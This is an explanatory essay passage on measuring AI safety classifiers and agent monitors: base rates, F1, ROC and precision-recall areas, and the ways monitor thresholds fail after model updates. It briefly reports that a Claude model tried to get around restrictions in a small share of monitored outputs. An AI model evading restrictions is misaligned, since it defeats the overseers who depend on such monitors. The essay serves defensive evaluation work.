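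A score can treat a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm even when it weights the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, because the two rates cover very different numbers of requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 ordinary requests for each attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

### Scores that take no skill

F1 can be high for a system that ignores the case, as the R-Judge results showed. Always answering "harmful" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π, so their harmonic mean is

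F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Always answering "harmful" has the highest F1 of any no-skill strategy, because flagging only a random share of responses gives the same precision but lower recall.

When a classifier gives each response a score, evaluators usually summarise its performance with the area under one of two curves. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. If the scores are random, harmful and harmless responses are equally likely to be flagged. Sensitivity then equals the false-alarm rate, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5. Precision is about π at every threshold, so the area under the precision-recall curve is also about π.

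| Metric | System without skill | Formula | 50% harmful | 8% harmful | 0.5% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Always "harmless" | 1 − π | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| F1 | Always "harmful" | 2π/(1 + π) | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | Random scores | π | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Area under ROC curve | Random scores | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A classifier with no skill can score high accuracy when harmful cases are rare and high F1 when they are common. The no-skill values of ROC area and balanced accuracy are the same at every prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing in 2015 that summaries based on precision depend on prevalence in a way that ROC summaries do not.

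### Choosing between the two areas

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the common claim that the precision-recall area is better for rare classes because the ROC area looks too good there. They found 424 papers making the claim. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

The area under the ROC curve penalises a ranking mistake equally wherever it occurs, while the area under the precision-recall curve penalises mistakes near the top much more. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 responses, 50 of them harmful, and puts a harmless one immediately above a harmful one. Swapping the two raises the ROC area by 1/(50 × 950), or about 0.00002, regardless of their position. If they are the top two responses, the swap raises the precision-recall area by about 0.01. If the harmful one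 is the 40th harmful response and is in 400th place, the swap adds only about 0.000005, or 2,000 times less.

The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, and also when misses are very harmful, since the cases likely to be missed have low scores. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms do more harm than misses and only the highest-scoring cases will be followed up, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug trials.

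They also warn against using the precision-recall area when groups have different prevalences. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the overall area favoured the group with more positives, and in one version made the ranking worse within the other group. On real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and clearer where the prevalences differed more. A classifier that covers one common harm and one rare harm might have the same problem, because improvements on the common harm would raise its score more.

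Neither recommendation quite fits a safety classifier on a popular chatbot. Misses may do serious harm, but the developer can flag only a tiny share of traffic, and so uses only the top of the classifier's ranking. Nearly all of the ROC area comes from thresholds that would flag far too much. In principle, a classifier could have a ROC area of 0.999 and still catch nothing at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The precision-recall area gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but it also averages over thresholds that nobody would use.

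### Two monitors with the same F1

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict that an AI agent's plan will end in something unethical. It pairs plans for the same task, one ethical throughout and one that leads to an unethical act, across five domains, including academia and politics. The monitor sees only the steps before that act, each of which looks acceptable by itself. Half the plans are unethical, so a monitor that always answers "unethical" earns an F1 of 0.667 without distinguishing between the plans.

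The instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the main comparison, had an F1 score of exactly 0.667 in all five domains. Three dedicated guardrail models from the Qwen3Guard family averaged between 0.18 and 0.26. On F1 alone, they look much worse than a system that flags everything.

But the guardrail models' F1 doesn't show whether they have any skill. A model that caught 10% of the unethical plans and never raised a false alarm would be a weak but real detector, with an F1 of about 0.18 and a Youden's J of 0.10. A model that flagged 11% of all plans at random would have about the same F1 but a J of zero. The published results don't include the guardrail models' miss rates or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell which of these they more closely resemble.

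For other models, an appendix gives the miss rate and the precision that each would have if 8% of plans were unethical. We can work back from these to the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

The table does this for the academic domain, where the appendix agrees with the published F1 scores of these models. (In some other rows it doesn't. The results listed there for the smallest Qwen model, for instance, can't produce an F1 of 0.667.)

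| Monitor | F1 | Unethical plans caught | Ethical plans flagged | J | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.668 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.671 | 51% | 0% | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.849 | 80% | 9% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.876 | 78% | 0% | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.891 | 92% | 14% | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The first two monitors, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, have almost the same F1. Gemma3-4B flags nearly every plan, so its precision equals the base rate. Qwen3-4B catches half of the unethical plans with no false alarms, which would make it useful in most settings. Youden's J separates the two, at about 0 for Gemma3-4B and 0.5 for Qwen3-4B.

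J doesn't separate Gemma3-27B from GPT-5.4, however. Among 1,000 plans of which 80 were unethical, Gemma3-27B would catch 73 and wrongly flag 129, while GPT-5.4 would catch 62 and wrongly flag none. Gemma3-27B therefore raises about 12 false alarms for each extra unethical plan it catches. A team with reviewers to spare might accept that, but one that wanted to halt agents automatically would probably prefer GPT-5.4, although it has the lower F1.

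The same consideration qualifies one of the benchmark's main conclusions, that letting models reason before answering makes them worse monitors. In the academic domain, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's miss rate from 20% to 40%, but it also raised its precision at the 8% base rate from 0.45 to 1.00. Whether this made it a worse monitor depends on how much a false alarm matters relative to a miss. The conclusion does hold for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, because reasoning raised its miss rate and lowered its precision.

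A precision of 1.00 on the benchmark doesn't guarantee high precision when unethical plans are rare. The benchmark appears, from its miss rates, to have about 200 pairs per domain, or 1,000 in all. A monitor with no false alarms on 1,000 ethical plans could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If only 0.5% of plans were unethical, that rate would make about half of GPT-5.4's alarms false.

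### How rare harmful cases are in practice

A developer needs an estimate of prevalence to calculate precision in real use, and published figures differ by orders of magnitude. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from studies of malicious requests in chat logs, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. Misbehaviour can be far rarer. Anthropic saw Claude Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally. At 0.01%, a monitor with Gemma3-27B's error rates would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each true one.

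A dataset described as natural may still overrepresent harmful cases. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a classifier to detect unsafe requests from users in Taiwan. Of the 18,134 prompts they collected, 7.18% are unsafe, a share they say reflects real conversations between users and AI. But 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts were variants written by a language model, and another 621 came from an internet forum. Only 48 came from the real chat logs, which held 21,012 different prompts.

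That is 0.23%, about a thirtieth of the stated rate. The true share could be higher, because people labelled only the 930 prompts that automatic tools had picked out, and the tools may have missed some unsafe ones. The test set is 20% unsafe. The table shows precision at all three rates, calculated from the published results for TWGuard and its base model, Llama Guard 3.

| Share of prompts that are unsafe | TWGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
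|---|---|---|
| 20% (test set) | 99% | 84% |
| 7.18% (whole collection) | 97% | 62% |
| 0.23% (found in chat logs) | 53% | 5% |

Both classifiers look usable on the test set. But at the rate of harmful cases found in the chat logs, about half of TWGuard's alarms and 19 in 20 of Llama Guard's would be false.

The figure for TWGuard is uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm among 532 safe prompts. A 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.03% to 1.1%, so its precision when 0.23% of prompts are unsafe could be anywhere from 17% to 87%. The test set has enough safe prompts to show that TWGuard is better than Llama Guard, but too few to predict its performance when unsafe prompts are this rare.

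*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since developers rarely know the exact one. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. To keep that precision when attacks are ten times rarer, the defence can wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of legitimate interactions. Another option is to check only high-stakes decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases.

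Prevalence also affects how many failures users will encounter. For each kind of harmful request, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share that a model fails to refuse by how often that kind appears in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A 1% failure rate on a common kind of request produces many more harmful replies than the same rate on a rare one. This calculation estimates how often failures occur but not how severe they are, so a rare kind of request may still deserve the most attention if a single failure could be catastrophic.

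### False alarms in deployed systems

The most detailed figures from real traffic are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, refused 0.38% of queries in production. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version in the background on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

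The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries, so at most one query in 2,000 was a false alarm. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged queries were harmful, so precision is unknown. It could be no higher than 2% if one query in 100,000 were harmful, but could be as high as 80% if 40 were. A developer can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of the flagged queries. Measuring recall on real traffic is much harder, because the missed cases are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones.

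An average over all traffic can also hide high false-alarm rates for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested the first version of the classifier on harmless chemistry questions. The classifier flagged 1.5% of those from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. A chemist could therefore find a classifier close to unusable even if its average refusal rate is 0.38%. Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern in classifiers for cyberattacks. The last column of the table below is calculated from its rates for attacks and ordinary coding prompts.

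| Classifier | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Attacks missed | Precision if 1 request in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 30% |

Kramár and colleagues accepted more false alarms on security questions by weighting those errors much less than errors on ordinary requests. This keeps the total number of false alarms low, but security professionals bear most of the inconvenience.

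A model's own refusals can be treated as alarms. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen toxin and harmless sequences, and recorded how often each one refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. Sonnet has the higher sensitivity, but Opus has the higher J, at 0.70 against 0.45. If 1% of sequences were toxins, 2% of Sonnet's refusals and 10% of Opus's would be correct.

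A reported drop in false alarms can also put a limit on a classifier's precision. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system hands a flagged query to a less capable model, by about 85% in testing. If the update let through nothing that it should have caught, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary, and the old classifier's precision was at most 15%. The new classifier's precision could still be low. For example, a classifier that went from 100 flags with 3 correct to 15 flags with the same 3 correct would have a precision of 20%.

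### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Since false alarms usually limit what a developer can deploy, a useful way to compare classifiers is to allow each of them the same number. The measure is called recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and evaluators calculate it in three steps:

1. Score a large set of harmless cases with the classifier.
2. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 0.1%, score above it.
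3. Report the share of harmful cases that score above the same threshold.

Recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate doesn't depend on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the test, and it describes the classifier at a threshold someone might use. Combined with an estimate of prevalence, it also gives precision. A classifier with 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 82% if 0.5% of cases were harmful, and 31% if 0.05% were.

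The first step needs many harmless cases. With 1,000, a false positive rate of 0.1% means only one case scores above the threshold, so a single odd example could determine the result. Even with 10,000, the result depends on only ten cases.

The harmless cases also have to resemble real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, before comparing how well the classifiers withstood attempts to obtain harmful answers. On production traffic, two of these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries, so one refused almost twice as often as the other despite their equal rates on WildChat.

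Medical researchers sometimes fix recall instead and report precision. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus, with entries scored on precision at 90% recall. The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 abnormal ones, a far higher share of abnormal images than doctors would see. The organisers therefore kept all the normal images and repeatedly drew small samples of the abnormal ones, at a ratio of 100 normal to 1 abnormal. This let them use many abnormal images overall while scoring precision at a realistic prevalence. Several entries separated the two kinds of image well, but most had low precision. At that ratio and 90% recall, half of a system's alarms are false even if it flags only 0.9% of normal images.

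A threshold that gives the right false-alarm rate may stop doing so when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model whose activations the probes read with an updated version. In 18 comparisons covering 16 updates to public models, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

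The ROC area never changed by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so a check based on it would have raised no concern. The ROC area depends only on how the classifier ranks prompts. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the ROC area stay the same, but many harmless prompts can move above a fixed threshold. With 0.5% of prompts harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 31%. At a 15% false-alarm rate, precision would be about 3% even if the probe caught every harmful prompt.

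Correcting the false-alarm rate requires no new labels. In all nine comparisons from the first part of the study, Shire and Kim brought the rate back to its target by scoring stored harmless prompts with the updated model and setting the threshold again.

### Low precision in a first filter

A classifier can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, if a more accurate check follows. When 0.5% of responses are harmful, the example judge flags 4,380 of 100,000 responses, and only 400 of those (9%) are harmful. A reviewer who reads only the flagged responses finds 80% of the harmful ones while reading about 4% of the total.

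The second check can also be a classifier. If it catches 90% of the harmful responses it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will flag 360 of the 400 harmful responses and about 80 of the 3,980 harmless ones. This raises precision from 9% to 82%, but overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72% because both classifiers must now catch a harmful response. Developers therefore usually set the first classifier's threshold low, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing harmful responses at that stage.

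In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more, and their combined score decides whether to refuse. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in 100 of the probe's alarms would have led to a refusal. The probe was useful as a first stage, even though that rate would make it look like a failure if judged alone. It helped reduce the compute needed to about one-fortieth of what an earlier system used by running a large classifier on everything, and testers found serious weaknesses less often in the newer system.

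The gain in precision depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the second classifier flagged the same harmless responses as the first, it would remove few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

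Kramár and colleagues use a different arrangement, in which the probe classifies requests with clearly high or low scores and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination of the probe and Flash that had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the reductions in error are less certain than the cost saving.
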